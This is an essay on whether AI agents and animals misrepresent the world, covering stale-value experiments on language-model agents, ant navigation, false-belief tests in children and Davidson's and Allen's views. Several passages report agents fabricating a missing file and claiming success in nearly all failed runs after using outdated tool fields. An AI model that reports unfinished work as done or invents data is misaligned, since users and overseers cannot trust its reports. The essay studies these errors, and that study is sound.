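Language models have a tendency of this kind. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) reports that models assign higher probabilities to words that have appeared in the prompt. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, found the same for whole sentences in 26 models. When "Paris is part of France" precedes a question about which country Tokyo is in, models become more likely to reply with that sentence. A false sentence such as "Tokyo is part of France" also becomes more probable if the prompt contains it. A model can still give the right answer despite these shifts in probability. The effect shrinks as models grow, so it may matter less for the largest agents.

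Liu and Chu traced the effect to 2–4% of the models' attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. Turning these heads off reduced the effect without harming performance. The same could be tried in agents built on open models. If stale answers remained just as common with the heads off, this kind of copying would be a poor explanation for them.

An easier test is to add a line to the text after the agent has read the file, mentioning "staging" in connection with some other project. An agent that copies the last name it saw should now type "staging" with a probability of 0.9, so each time the agent types "test" instead, the result favours the stale-state hypothesis by 18 to one. The experiment would not rule out a more selective rule, such as copying the last name that appeared in the contents of this particular file. But the more selective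 the rule, the more it resembles using information about the file.

### Consistent errors and wrong goals

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, offer a more general way to separate consistent errors from scattered ones. They give a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is the spread of its answers around that average. The researchers then calculate what share of the error is variance.

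In the invented case, variance makes up about 9% of the total error under the squared-error version of this measure. It would make up 33% if the agent picked uniformly at random among the three wrong names. The other two thirds would still count as bias, because an agent that is always wrong has an average answer far from the truth, however much its answers vary. The measure separates the two cases, but it doesn't reflect which wrong name the agent prefers, and the argument from error depends on that preference.

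Hägele and colleagues interpret bias as the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. An agent with the right goal would also be biased if it relied on an outdated value from a file, because it would keep making the same mistake. The two agents differ in how they respond to new information. The agent with the outdated value should stop making the mistake once it learns what the file now contains, while an agent whose only goal is to have the job marked as finished has no reason to stop.

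Their main result was that the share of error due to variance grew as models reasoned longer and took more actions. Slips may therefore hide stale values in long tasks, so it would help to keep the interval between the change and the act short. Repeating the test would also help, because in their experiments, averaging a model's answers over several attempts reduced variance in proportion to the number of attempts and left bias unchanged. A majority vote over the 20 invented runs would discard "staging" and "backup" and keep "test".

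### Two roles that disagree about the same screen

Agents can also be wrong about something in front of them, even when nothing has changed. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, studied systems in which a planner role sets a sub-goal and an actor role chooses the moves. The tasks were Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, and MiniGrid, a set of small rooms with keys, doors and obstacles. Both roles filled in the same short form about the current screen, covering facts such as what lay on each side of the player. In one Sokoban run, the actor reported empty floor above the player when there was a box there. It then moved up, which made sense given the report, and pushed the box against a wall.

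Disagreement between the roles might only be noise, since a model that sees the same screen twice can describe it in two ways. To check, Li and colleagues took 300 fixed observations and had one model play both roles, sampling eight responses from each role every time. With screenshots, two responses from Claude Opus 5 as planner disagreed 25.8% of the time, and two from Opus 5 as actor 29.1%. A planner's response and an actor's response disagreed 50.3% of the time. They measured the excess as

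*E* = *D*(cross) − ½[*D*(planner) + *D*(actor)],

which comes to 22.8 percentage points for Opus 5.

This is a good measure, for a reason that a little algebra brings out. Let *p*ᵥ be the probability that the planner gives description *v* of a certain screen, and *q*ᵥ the probability that the actor does. Two planner responses agree with probability Σ*p*ᵥ², two actor responses with probability Σ*q*ᵥ², and one of each with probability Σ*p*ᵥ*q*ᵥ. The expected excess is therefore

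½ Σ(*p*ᵥ − *q*ᵥ)².

If one role gives each description as often as the other does, the excess is zero, however noisy the descriptions are. Random slips can raise all three rates of disagreement, but they can't produce an excess by themselves. With screenshots, all eight models that Li and colleagues tested had an excess whose 95% confidence interval lay above zero.

So the role a model plays affects how it describes a screen, and whenever two definite descriptions conflict, at least one is false. The excess doesn't show which, but in complete runs with Opus 5 in both roles, the planner's form was entirely correct 88.2% of the time and the actor's only 76.4%. The excess also doesn't show that the forms reveal what guided the moves. Li and colleagues treat the forms as proxies and don't assume that they express the models' internal beliefs.

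The cause of the excess is also uncertain. The roles have different instructions and histories, and the actor also receives a sub-goal, so it might be describing the screen in a way that suits the sub-goal. Some of the excess comes from visual errors. When structured text replaced the screenshots, the excess for Opus 5 fell to about 3.4 points. For a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, it rose from about 28.5 to about 35.9, so visual errors don't fully explain the excess.

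Another of their experiments tests the causes of action more directly. They gave actors sub-goals that were impossible from the current Sokoban position, where the right response is to hand control back to the planner. GPT-5.6-sol did this in 0.4% of its responses, but in 94.5% when the prompt also contained relevant facts that Opus 5 had read off the screen. With random values in the same format, the rate was 0.1%, so the facts themselves caused the improvement. An actor that responds this well to the facts probably doesn't have a broken link or a different goal, so false or missing content is the more likely problem. Qwen3-VL-8B improved only from 5.0% to 29.2%, and often carried on with an impossible sub-goal even with the facts in its prompt.

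### Missing facts and outdated standards

The Sokoban experiment can't show whether the actor had the position wrong or had never worked it out. To isolate the effect of ignorance, Mohammadi and colleagues built coding tasks with eight groups of files, each depending on a secret number stored in one place. For every number they removed, the typical run failed exactly the four tests that depended on it.

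When all eight numbers were missing, the agents behaved very differently. In all eight of its runs, Opus, running in Claude Code, reported that it could not proceed. Haiku did so in one of eight runs and made up the missing file in three. GPT-5, running in Codex, never reported a problem. Ignorance therefore doesn't always produce the same behaviour. A made-up number, like an answer fabricated after a tool fails, also differs from a stale value because it was never true of anything the agent had read. But an agent that starts out ignorant may invent a file, read it back later and then treat the number as a fact.

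Ignorance does not always produce scattered errors either. In another experiment, the experimenters changed the names in a well-known library, then asked models to update code that used it, without giving them access to any files. In 66 of 70 trials, across seven families of models, the code passed the same 24 of 79 tests, probably because the models had learned the same things in training and had the same gaps. This regularity lets us predict which tests will fail. A stale value also lets us predict what the agent will do instead, and premise 2 of the argument from error requires that more specific prediction.

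In a related set of 52 trials, the experimenters varied how many names they changed, and many files ended up with both the old and the new version of a name. This happened with 8% of the changed names when they changed five and 39% when they changed nineteen. An agent with a settled false belief about a name would probably use the same version throughout, so the mixtures look more like the result of two competing habits.

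In another experiment, Mohammadi and colleagues compared agents that had no information with agents that had the wrong information. They gave agents a project whose code followed good practice, such as storing money as whole cents, and asked them to write more of it. Some agents also had a written standard that agreed with the code, some had no standard, and some had a standard that required the worse practice, as an outdated document might. They ran ten trials in each condition and scored 3,385 decisions in all. The agents chose the better practice 100% of the time with the correct standard, 33% with none and 0% with the outdated one.

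The outdated standard was thus worse than no standard. Without one, the agents had to rely on the code and their own habits, which led them to the better practice a third of the time. When they had the outdated standard, they followed it instead. False information is probably worse than missing information in general, because an agent that lacks a fact may still get it from another source, which it may not use if it already has a wrong answer.

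However, it is doubtful that these agents had false content about anything. A standard is an instruction about how to write code. An agent could correctly represent the existing code as storing money in whole cents and still write something different because the document told it to. Deference to the document therefore predicts the same 0% as false content. An earlier set of 39 trials supports deference, since the agents followed the document over the code in every contested decision, whether the document recommended the better or the worse practice. Mohammadi and colleagues leave open whether this was due to the document's authority, its form or the order in which the agents read the material.

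The experiment would be a better test of misrepresentation if the document contained a factual claim instead of a rule. For example, it could describe a function as returning amounts in cents when the function now returns dollars. An agent that divides the result by 100 can't be obeying an instruction, because the document doesn't contain one. If the agent stops dividing after it reads the function's code, the error is also correctable.

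## What mistaken animals and children have been taken to show

Animals and very young children can't explain what they take to be true, so psychologists have to infer it from their behavior. As with the frog, their successes don't help much. A monkey that goes straight to the cup with a banana under it may be remembering where the banana went or smelling it now. Memory and smell would lead it to different cups only if someone had moved the banana without the monkey seeing.

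Errors can also show what correct choices are based on. Chimpanzees are very good at picking the larger of two amounts of food, but Beran, in *To Err Is (Not Only) Human*, describes them choosing the smaller total when it includes the largest single piece. Piece size may therefore influence their correct choices too.

### The replies to Premack and Woodruff

Error became a standard test in a debate over a slightly different question, whether animals and children attribute mental states to others. Premack and Woodruff's *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?* raised the question in 1978. They showed a chimpanzee called Sarah films of a person with a practical problem, such as an unplugged heater, and she picked out photographs of solutions.

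Several philosophers replied that correctly predicting what another animal will do proves little about whether the predictor is thinking about the other's mind. Bloom and German (2000), in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*, credit the point to Daniel Dennett and others. Suppose one animal knows that there is chocolate in a basket and sees another looking for food. It can expect the other to look in the basket because the chocolate is there, without any thought about the other's mind. Dennett's example of a better case was children at a Punch and Judy show, who squeal as Punch prepares to throw a box over a cliff because they saw Judy escape from it while his back was turned.

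Gilbert Harman suggested a false-belief test for chimpanzees. One chimpanzee sees a second chimpanzee watch someone put a banana in one of two pots. While the second is distracted, someone moves the banana to the other pot. If the first chimpanzee expects the second to reach into the original pot, it seems to grasp that a belief can be false.

Bennett (1978), in *Commentary on three papers about animal cognition*, made a similar proposal, in which the chimpanzee Sarah sees someone turn a key or sneak a box away while the other party isn't looking. He warned that an animal's behaviour shows what it thinks only if we assume something about what it wants, and shows what it wants only if we assume something about what it thinks. He therefore recommended tasks in which she pursues her own ordinary goals and has to anticipate a partner who shares them. He also held that we should credit Sarah with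 beliefs about beliefs only if she would otherwise need an extremely complex set of rules about behaviour to reach the same predictions. A single prediction that someone will return to the old place doesn't meet this standard, because she could make it with the very simple rule that people look where they left things.

### Maxi's chocolate

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner turned the idea into a test for children in 1983. In their best-known story, a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a cupboard. While he is out, his mother moves it elsewhere. The child being tested, who has seen the move, has to indicate where Maxi will look when he comes back. According to the abstract reproduced in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*, none of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the original place in both of two such stories, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine. The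 four- to six-year-olds who went wrong had usually remembered where the object started, so forgetting doesn't explain most of the failures.

Later studies confirmed that children under four typically answer with the object's real location. Bloom and German doubt that this shows a failure to understand belief. Three-year-olds also fail when asked about a photograph of a scene that has since changed, a task that involves no false beliefs. Some fail even when the task involves no representations at all and they only have to set aside one visible arrangement to report another. Bloom and German conclude that failing the test reveals little but that passing it is informative.

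Passing may be less informative than they thought. With two boxes, a child could reason that Maxi didn't see the move, so he doesn't know where the chocolate is and will look in the wrong box. The only wrong box is the one where Maxi left the chocolate. *Children do not understand concept of others having false beliefs* (Medical Xpress, 2021) reports research that added a third box. Four- and five-year-olds then tended to guess between the two empty boxes, and children didn't answer reliably until they were six or seven. The younger children may have understood that Maxi was ignorant without understanding that he had a particular false belief. Any test with only two possible outcomes has the same weakness, which is why the invented test in the previous section used four database names.

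The transfer story also tests the child who hears it, and Maxi's false belief is simply part of the story. An agent that faces an unseen change is in Maxi's position, so we can't learn from the children's results whether something in that position has beliefs. A clockwork Maxi built to return to the cupboard would go to the same place as the boy, just as the program with the stored variable would make the same error as the agent. We credit the boy with a belief because we also expect him to do things like tell his sister where the chocolate is, be puzzled by the empty cupboard, and look elsewhere once his mother explains. Animal experiments are more relevant because in many of them the animal being tested is the one that missed the change.

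### Ants, monkeys and jays

Ants provide the simplest case. A foraging ant keeps a running total of the directions and distances it has walked, which gives it the straight line home. Biologists call this process path integration and its result the home vector. Being carried adds nothing to the total, so an experimenter can make the vector false by carrying the ant somewhere else.

Yilmaz, Gagnon and colleagues (2022), in *The balbyter ant Camponotus fulvopilosus combines several navigational strategies to support homing*, trained ants to visit a feeder 1.25 metres from their nest. They then caught some at the feeder and released them half a metre to one side. These ants set off towards where the nest would have been if it had moved with them. They ran about 48 centimetres on average if released to the left and 65 if released to the right, then curved towards the real nest. Ants released on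 the far side of the nest at first ran directly away from it.

As a control, the researchers also tested ants caught just before they entered the nest, which had almost no vector left. These ants headed roughly towards the real nest from the start when released beside the feeder. The researchers released both groups in the same places, with the same landmarks, so the stored vector probably caused the difference.

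Desert ants on the bare salt pans of Tunisia rely on their vectors even more. *Vector-based navigation in desert ants* (Voegeli, Sommer and colleagues, 2024) describes how an ant carried by an experimenter from a food site to its own nest entrance hurries away in the direction that would have taken it home from the food. It does this despite the nest's smell and the nestmates rushing in and out.

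Voegeli and colleagues could also predict how large an error would be. They trained ants to visit two feeders 4.1 metres apart, through channels from which the ants could see only a strip of sky. Earlier research had shown that this restricted view distorts the ants' compass by an amount that depends on the time of day and the direction of the channel. From those data, the researchers calculated that the feeders should seem to the ants anywhere from 2.3 to 5.7 metres apart. They then removed both feeders. Ants that couldn't find the first went on to search for the second, and their searches peaked closer to its calculated position than to its true one, whether the calculated position was too near or too far away. The groups had only 11 to 16 ants each, but ordinary scatter wouldn't shift the peaks in the predicted direction every time.

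Evidence only partly corrects these errors. The balbyter ants corrected their course after roughly half a metre, using landmarks. A desert ant's vector returns to zero only once the ant is inside the nest. If experimenters repeatedly move the ant between finding food and starting home, it adjusts its homeward direction somewhat but never learns the direct route, even after dozens of trips. Its outward direction to the food shifts by the same angle, which suggests that both journeys use the same stored information. Desert ants also allow for error in a general way. According to *Aggressive conflict used as landmark information in homing desert ants*, an ant that doesn't find its nest where the vector ends runs in widening loops, and it searches a larger area after a longer trip, when its vector is less accurate. The home vector is a strong candidate for a state that misrepresents where the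 nest is, but an ant that runs away from its own nest entrance isn't responding to evidence as a believer normally would.

In 1928 the psychologist Otto Tinklepaugh reported that monkeys remembered what kind of food had been hidden as well as where. A monkey watched him put a piece of banana under one of two cups. He then replaced the banana, out of the monkey's sight, with lettuce, which his monkeys would ordinarily eat. The monkey went to the correct cup and reached for the food, but left the lettuce. It looked in and around the cup, and occasionally turned and shrieked at the people in the room. Frustration at a poorer reward than usual might explain the shrieking, but a monkey that was only disappointed would have no reason to keep looking for the banana.

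In 2003, Nicola Clayton and colleagues showed that western scrub-jays can change where they search for hidden food without going back to look at it. The jays had learned that buried crickets were still fresh after one day but had spoiled after four. While some crickets were still buried, the researchers gave the birds new information about how fast crickets decay, and the jays reversed their search preferences. A simpler explanation is that they had lost interest in crickets in general, though even then they would have had to remember which sites contained them. If the researchers' interpretation is right, the jays combined a memory of a particular cache with a fact they learned later. This comes closer to revising a belief than anything in the ant experiments, because the new information changed how the jays treated food they hadn't seen since they hid it.

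### Errors that are harder to interpret

Some errors are predictable but suggest a much simpler cause. Harvester ants carry dead nestmates to a refuse pile, identifying them by chemicals that form as the bodies decay. Allen and Hauser (1991), in *Concept Attribution in Nonhuman Animals*, quote the biologist E. O. Wilson's report that the ants do the same with almost any object daubed with one of these chemicals, oleic acid, including a living nestmate.

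Allen and Hauser say that these ants can recognise dead nestmates, since in normal conditions the smell picks out the right bodies, but deny that the ants recognise them *as* dead. People can also mistake the living for the dead, but they then change what they accept as evidence of death. Since the invention of cardiopulmonary resuscitation, for example, they no longer treat the lack of a pulse as conclusive. On Allen and Hauser's view, people can do this because they represent death separately from its signs, whereas the ants only respond to one sign. The ant that carries out a live nestmate raises the same question about misrepresentation as the frog and the pellet, and the theories of content discussed earlier would differ over it in the same way.

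An error can also last because it stops the animal from encountering evidence against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Cognition* describes Dretske's example of a bird that eats a monarch butterfly, vomits, and avoids monarchs from then on. It also avoids viceroys, which look almost the same but aren't poisonous. Dretske thinks the content of the bird's thought explains its behaviour in both cases. The bird never discovers its mistake about viceroys because it never eats one. This persistence doesn't show that the bird can't learn from its mistake, and an experimenter would have to get it to taste a viceroy to find out.

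The most famous story of rigid insect behaviour is unreliable. A digger wasp brings a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance and goes inside, apparently to check the nest. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she comes out, drags it back to the entrance and goes in to check again. In the popular version, she does this forty times. NC State University's *Case Study* still describes the behaviour as highly rigid, and philosophers have often used the story to illustrate mindlessness.

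*The Sphex story* (Keijzer 2013) traces the anecdote to the French naturalist Henri Fabre. Fabre moved one wasp's cricket forty times while the wasp was checking its burrow, but he also reported that wasps in another colony dragged the cricket straight in after two or three attempts. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham found that their wasp stopped checking after four to seven repetitions. Jane Brockmann published the most systematic test in 1985. She moved the prey of 31 wasps to as many as 15 different places. Twelve wasps repeated the visit to the burrow every time, ten stopped repeating it, five gave up looking for the prey, and four didn't finish for other reasons.

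The repeated visits may not be mistakes. Some wasps use them to turn round, which they must do before pulling the prey in. Parasites are also common, so a nest that was safe a minute ago may be worth checking again. The visits also don't fit the pattern of the displaced ants, because the wasp finds the cricket in its new place each time, so she isn't wrong about where it is. At most, the story shows that some wasps are slow to change a routine.

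### Davidson on surprise

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that no animal without language has beliefs, so none of these cases could be a false belief. One of his reasons is that having any belief requires having many others. On his view, a dog barking up a tree believes that a cat is up there only if it has the concepts of a cat and a tree, and having those concepts requires many further beliefs about cats and trees, not just the ability to tell cats from other things.

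His other reason concerns error directly. Suppose a man believes there is a coin in his pocket, reaches in and finds nothing. He is surprised, and on Davidson's account this involves more than being startled, because the man realises that his belief was false. To realise this, he must have the idea of a belief, and of a world that can be different from what he believes. Davidson thought that a creature needs this idea to have any beliefs at all, and that it can get the idea only through language.

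Tinklepaugh's monkey looks like a counterexample, since it had no language and seemed surprised. Davidson could reply that the monkey noticed that the lettuce was different from what it expected, without noticing that its expectation had been false. That seems a fair description of the evidence. But if the monkey could expect a banana without thinking about its own expectation, it isn't obvious why it couldn't also have believed that the banana was there. Davidson's example shows that reflective surprise requires the concept of belief, but his further claim that all belief requires it needs separate support.

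The results with children make the further claim harder to accept. Many three-year-olds talk fluently about where their toys are, but on the traditional reading of Wimmer and Perner's test they don't understand that beliefs can be false. If Davidson and the traditional reading were both right, those children would have no beliefs about where their toys are. A defender of Davidson can reply, following Bloom and German, that the children understand false belief but find the test too difficult. That seems better than denying that they have such beliefs, but it makes Davidson's theory depend on an unsettled question in developmental psychology.

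### Allen's three conditions

Allen (1999), in *Animal Concepts Revisited*, looks for evidence that an animal can recognise error without requiring it to talk about error. He proposes that we may reasonably attribute a concept of *X* to an organism when it

1. systematically discriminates some *X*s from some non-*X*s;
2. can detect some of its own errors in discriminating them; and
3. can learn to discriminate them better as a result.

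The first condition is fairly easy to meet. Richard Herrnstein and his colleagues trained pigeons to peck when a picture contained a tree, and the pigeons coped with distant trees, parts of trees and misleading pictures of celery. Allen and Hauser compare them to someone who has learned to pick out the distributors in a heap of car parts by their shape, with no idea what a distributor does. The other two conditions are meant to exclude such cases. To notice that it has misclassified something, Allen argues, an animal needs an internal standard that doesn't depend on how the thing looks at that moment. (Some philosophers go further and make the ability to detect error a condition on representing anything at all.)

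Vervet monkeys are a possible example. They have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, and young vervets sometimes give the wrong call but improve with age. This suggests learning, but doesn't establish the second condition. If older monkeys' reactions gradually shape the calls of the young, a young vervet could improve without registering that a particular call was wrong. Researchers would need to see a young vervet correct itself, for example by breaking off an eagle call when the bird turns out to be harmless, and then being more careful with similar birds.

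Allen describes his approach as empirical. He offers the three conditions as evidence of having a concept, not as an analysis of what a concept is, and says they need be neither necessary nor sufficient for having one. He compares them to a victim's blood on someone's socks, which is good evidence of murder although murder has nothing to do with socks. The comparison is doubtful because people already know what murder is, whereas the dispute about animals is partly over what would count as having a concept without language. Observation can establish whether a vervet meets the conditions, but not whether a creature that meets them should be credited with a concept. Davidson would deny that it should, and a monkey that passed Allen's test would give him no reason to change his mind unless he first accepted a less demanding idea of what a concept is.

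## Acting on files, pages and records that have changed

An ant that an experimenter has carried sideways runs in the direction that would have led to its nest if it had not been moved. In the *EnvOS* experiments, Kadu and colleagues similarly let a language-model agent read a value in a web application, changed the value without telling the agent, and recorded what it did next. If premise 2 is right, the agent's mistakes should be actions that would have been correct if the value had not changed.

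### How the record changes

The change must come after the agent has read the old value, or the agent has nothing outdated to rely on. In EnvOS, the application first sends the agent a page containing the old value. The next time the agent makes a particular kind of request, such as opening a booking form, the application replaces the value in its database. It does this only once and without notice, but the agent can return to the source page and find the new value. When the agent books an appointment or approves a payment, a program compares the result with the value current at that moment.

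Kadu and colleagues abandoned an earlier design in which the change happened only if the agent revisited a certain page. In 3 of 12 runs the change never happened, and if the agent had succeeded in one of those runs, it would have looked as if it had recovered from the change.

These agents also kept less of what they had read than the agent in the database example. At each step the model received the current page, a list of its earlier actions and the short notes it had attached to them, but not earlier pages. The old value could therefore reach the final step only through something the agent had written or done, such as a note or a choice it had made in a form.

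### Clinic bookings and insurance claims

In the clinic task, the agent books a patient into a vaccination session after consulting a mailbox, a calendar and a booking portal. One page of the portal lists each session's clinic. After the agent views that page, the session moves to another clinic. Claude Opus 5 attempted the same 16 bookings under three conditions, which differed only in what the portal displayed just before the agent confirmed.

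The insurance task requires a calculation. The agent has to approve

min(amount claimed − deductible, policy limit),

and the limit changes after the agent has read the policy. Each model handled the same ten claims twice, once with nothing extra on the review page and once with the current policy displayed there.

| Task | Model | Extra information before the final step | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
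| Clinic booking | Claude Opus 5 | None | 0 of 16 |
| Clinic booking | Claude Opus 5 | Reminder to check, with a link to the source page | 2 of 16 |
| Clinic booking | Claude Opus 5 | Reminder, link and current location | 15 of 16 |
| Insurance claim | Claude Opus 5 | None | 10 of 10 |
| Insurance claim | Claude Opus 5 | Current policy | 10 of 10 |
| Insurance claim | Claude Sonnet 5 | None | 1 of 10 |
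| Insurance claim | Claude Sonnet 5 | Current policy | 9 of 10 |
| Insurance claim | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | None | 0 of 10 |
| Insurance claim | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Current policy | 5 of 10 |

Premise 2 depends more on the form of the failures than on their number. Opus 5 failed 30 times in the clinic task when the portal didn't display the current location, and the evaluator classified all 30 as bookings at the old clinic. Kadu and colleagues drew the old and new clinics from a pool of four names and rotated the pairs, so a preference for one clinic's name can't explain the result. This rotation provides the control for habit that the test for systematic error requires. The one failure when the portal displayed the current location was different, because the agent never completed a booking.

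The insurance errors are more revealing because the agent has to work out the amount. Sonnet 5 approved nine wrong amounts when it received no extra information, and each matches, to the cent, the formula's result with the old limit. Pasting the old limit into the form would have produced the same figure in seven of the nine claims, where the old limit was lower than the amount claimed minus the deductible, but not in the other two. One of those two was a claim for 4,206.18 with a deductible of 350.00. The limit had dropped from 6,725.00 to 1,700.00, so the agent should have approved 1,700.00. It approved 3,856.18, which is the claim minus the deductible.

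Ignoring the limit altogether would explain those two errors but not the other seven. Of these rules, only taking the smaller of the two quantities, using the old limit, fits all nine. Sonnet 5 therefore seems to have reasoned from the outdated limit, not just repeated it. This is evidence against the simplest form of copying, but an agent could also calculate correctly from a number that it treats only as something a page once displayed. The file-lock experiment, described later, is relevant to that possibility.

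### Were there matched controls?

Kadu and colleagues point out that their main comparisons don't measure the effect of the change itself, because the value changed in both conditions. They ran only one insurance claim per model with no change, and three in which an unrelated policy changed.

The records of individual runs still allow a small comparison of the same claims with and without a changed limit. Sonnet 5 approved 2,240.59 on one claim both when nothing had changed, which was correct, and when the limit had fallen to 1,400.00, which was wrong. On the three claims with an unrelated change, it correctly approved 1,400.00, 1,550.00 and 3,856.18. It wrongly approved the same amounts when the limits for those claims changed.

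These three are imperfect controls because the review page showed the policy in them but not in the test runs. Four claims is also a small number. But for each claim, the agent did the same thing whether or not the relevant limit had changed, and the action was wrong only because the limit had changed.

The evidence also depends on the agent having received the old value. Kadu and colleagues later reconstructed all 48 counted insurance runs with the two Claude models from the raw logs, and found that the text sent to the model before the change contained the old limit in every run. However, when another AI system generated 39 deliberately corrupted records to test their checking software, the software accepted 12 as clean, although Kadu and colleagues dispute whether some of those records should have counted as corrupt.

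### Why Opus 5 failed one task and passed the other

Opus 5 got every clinic booking wrong without extra information, but it got every insurance claim right. In all ten insurance runs, it reopened the policy record after the change. Sonnet 5 reopened it in only one run, the only one it got right.

The wording of the instructions may explain why Opus 5's results differed. The insurance task told the agent to use the limit "as it stands when you approve", which gives it a reason to check again, and the clinic task contained nothing similar. This is a guess, because the tasks also differ in other ways and no experiment varied the wording alone. Whatever the cause, the model doesn't always rely on outdated values. Premise 2 needs only some patterned errors, and these results don't show how often agents make them in general.

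It is also doubtful that the clinic agent was careless, because a state can be false and still reasonable to have. Nobody had told the agent that sessions might move, and a person who had just looked up a clinic's address would probably not check it again a minute later. In the insurance runs with the Claude models, the median time between the change and the approval was about 76 seconds.

### What the statistical tests cover

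Kadu and colleagues compared the conditions with a sign test, which counts only the cases where one condition succeeded and the other failed. In the clinic task, 13 bookings succeeded only when the portal displayed the current location, and none succeeded only with the reminder. If either outcome were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would have a probability of

2 × (1/2)¹³ ≈ 0.00024.

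After Holm's correction for running twelve tests, which multiplies the smallest probability by 12, the next smallest by 11, and so on, the figure becomes 0.0029, still well below the usual threshold of 0.05. The reminder alone did better than no information in only two bookings, too few to draw a conclusion either way. Opus 5 followed the link in only one of the 16 runs with the reminder, so in most of them it never received the evidence that the reminder pointed to.

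Sonnet 5's improvement on the insurance claims is less secure. It did better with the policy displayed on eight claims and better without it on none, which gives a p-value of 0.0078, or 0.078 after correction for twelve tests. But five of those tests belonged to comparisons that Kadu and colleagues never ran or never finished, which they counted as finding no effect. Correcting for only the seven completed tests by the same method would give about 0.039. The correction was also retrospective, because they fixed the list of twelve after the insurance results were in. They ran the Gemini comparison after fixing the list, and its uncorrected p-value is 0.0625.

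These tests all check whether displaying the new value helps. They don't apply to the match between Sonnet 5's wrong amounts and the old limits, which doesn't need a significance test because nine amounts are very unlikely to agree to the cent by chance.

Even where displaying the policy helped less, it changed how the model failed, which the success rate alone doesn't show. Without the policy displayed, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview approved an outdated amount in nine of the ten claims and ran out of steps in the other. With it displayed, the model approved no outdated amounts, getting five claims right and running out of steps in the other five.

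### Agents with experience and agents without

Every agent in EnvOS saw the old value, so the experiments can't show how an agent would have done without seeing it. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison for agents that had learned to use a tool before it changed.

The researchers built a small calendar, a task list and a mail client, each in two versions that differed in one detail. For example, one version of the calendar reads the invitees from a field called "attendees", and the other from a field called "guests". Some agents first completed a task on the version they would use in the final task, some on the other version, and some had no earlier task. The services accepted outdated requests without returning an error, so the calendar might store an event with no participants and reply only that it had accepted the request.

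The two groups with experience received the same final tasks and tools, and differed only in which version they had used before. Xu and colleagues ran every change in both directions, so an agent moved from "attendees" to "guests" in some runs and from "guests" to "attendees" in others. A preference for one of the words couldn't produce the same result both ways. They ran 12,624 trials with six models and excluded 136, mostly because the agent never completed the earlier task.

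The clearest results come from a condition in which the documentation gave the range of a number but not its meaning, for example that a priority is a whole number from 1 to 4 but not which end is highest. Agents with no experience succeeded in 63% of runs, those with valid experience in 100%, and those with outdated experience in 23%. Every agent in the last group used the old meaning in its first attempt.

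Ignorance can't explain that drop, because the agents with no experience knew less about the service than those with outdated experience, yet did much better. The outdated experience was also a claim about how a tool works, unlike the outdated coding standard described earlier, which was an instruction that an agent could simply obey.

In this condition, however, the user had stated the meaning during the earlier task, saying for instance that 4 was the highest priority, so the agents were relying partly on testimony. Xu and colleagues also tested agents with complete documentation and no such statement from the user. Agents without experience then succeeded in 88% to 100% of runs, depending on the kind of change, and those with valid experience always succeeded. Agents with outdated experience succeeded in 26% to 49% of runs, so the effect doesn't depend on the user having stated the meaning.

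The agents' final messages also don't suggest that they knew about the failure and hid it. With complete documentation, the agent reported that it had done the task in 347 of the 348 failed runs with outdated experience. The service had accepted the request, and few agents checked what it had stored. With the typed tools, whose definitions list the current fields, agents that used the old form and then checked the stored result corrected it in 94 of 97 runs.

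### Old facts or old routines

This pattern could arise partly because agents imitate their earlier call. When only the documentation described the calendar's fields, agents with experience reproduced the date format of their earlier call every time, although the task didn't require it. Agents without experience used that format in 77% of runs.

Xu and colleagues found stronger evidence of imitation when they replaced the agent's own earlier task with one they had written. When the written task included a step that checked the stored result, 84% of the agents with outdated experience checked their own result, compared with 30% after their own earlier task. Success rose from 46% to 88%. A false assumption about a field name wouldn't make an agent more likely to check its work, so the agents must have picked up the checking routine as well as the assumption.

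Simple imitation doesn't explain everything, though. One of the changes was to the numbering of weekdays. Suppose an agent has learned that 0 means Monday and must now set a review day to Wednesday. It enters 2, but in the new version 0 means Sunday, so the correct number is 3. If the earlier task involved Friday, the agent can't have copied the 2 from its earlier call. It has applied the old numbering to a new day. The priority tasks are weaker evidence because they always asked for the highest priority, so the agent could have copied the number from its earlier call.

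Agents also carried over the old usage when they no longer had the earlier conversation. In another set of runs, agents wrote notes for a later session, and between 60% and 73% of the notes recorded the old field or value. Outdated experience lowered success by 27 percentage points for agents with notes and by 53 for agents that still had the conversation in their context. Agents with notes consulted the documentation more often, but Xu and colleagues didn't test whether this explains the difference.

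Giving the agents more experience lowered their success rate after the change, from 46% with one earlier task in the conversation to 33% with three and 26% with ten. This result doesn't favour either explanation, because a longer run of successes should make an agent more likely to repeat the old method whether it treats those successes as evidence or imitates its context.

Some of the changes were visible to the agents. Even when the tool's definition listed the current field, "guests", an agent could still write the old one, "attendees". Agents with outdated experience used the old form in 69% of first attempts when the definition showed the change, which was less often than when they had to look in the documentation. In one run, an agent using GLM-5.3-Flash noticed that a field was missing from the current definition and kept it anyway, reasoning that the tool had accepted it before. The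 agent understood the definition but wrongly assumed that a tool which accepts a field also uses it. Such cases matter less for premise 2 than for premise 3, since the agent had evidence of the change and didn't act on it.

### Scrambled tools and broken plans

A tool's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a series of five tasks and 28 tools with meaningless names, such as "fn_x9". The agents had to find out what each tool did by trying it. In one condition, some tools swapped names between tasks. An agent that relied on what it had learned would then, for example, call the name that used to read a file and run a different tool.

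Across 15 models, the average number of tasks solved fell from 2.31 with stable names to 1.87 with changing ones. The effect differed greatly between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 3.80 tasks to 1.50, while Claude Sonnet 5 solved all five in every run under both conditions. Toh and colleagues report that some agents kept testing assumptions that the change had made false ("belief inertia"), while others searched through the tools again from the beginning.

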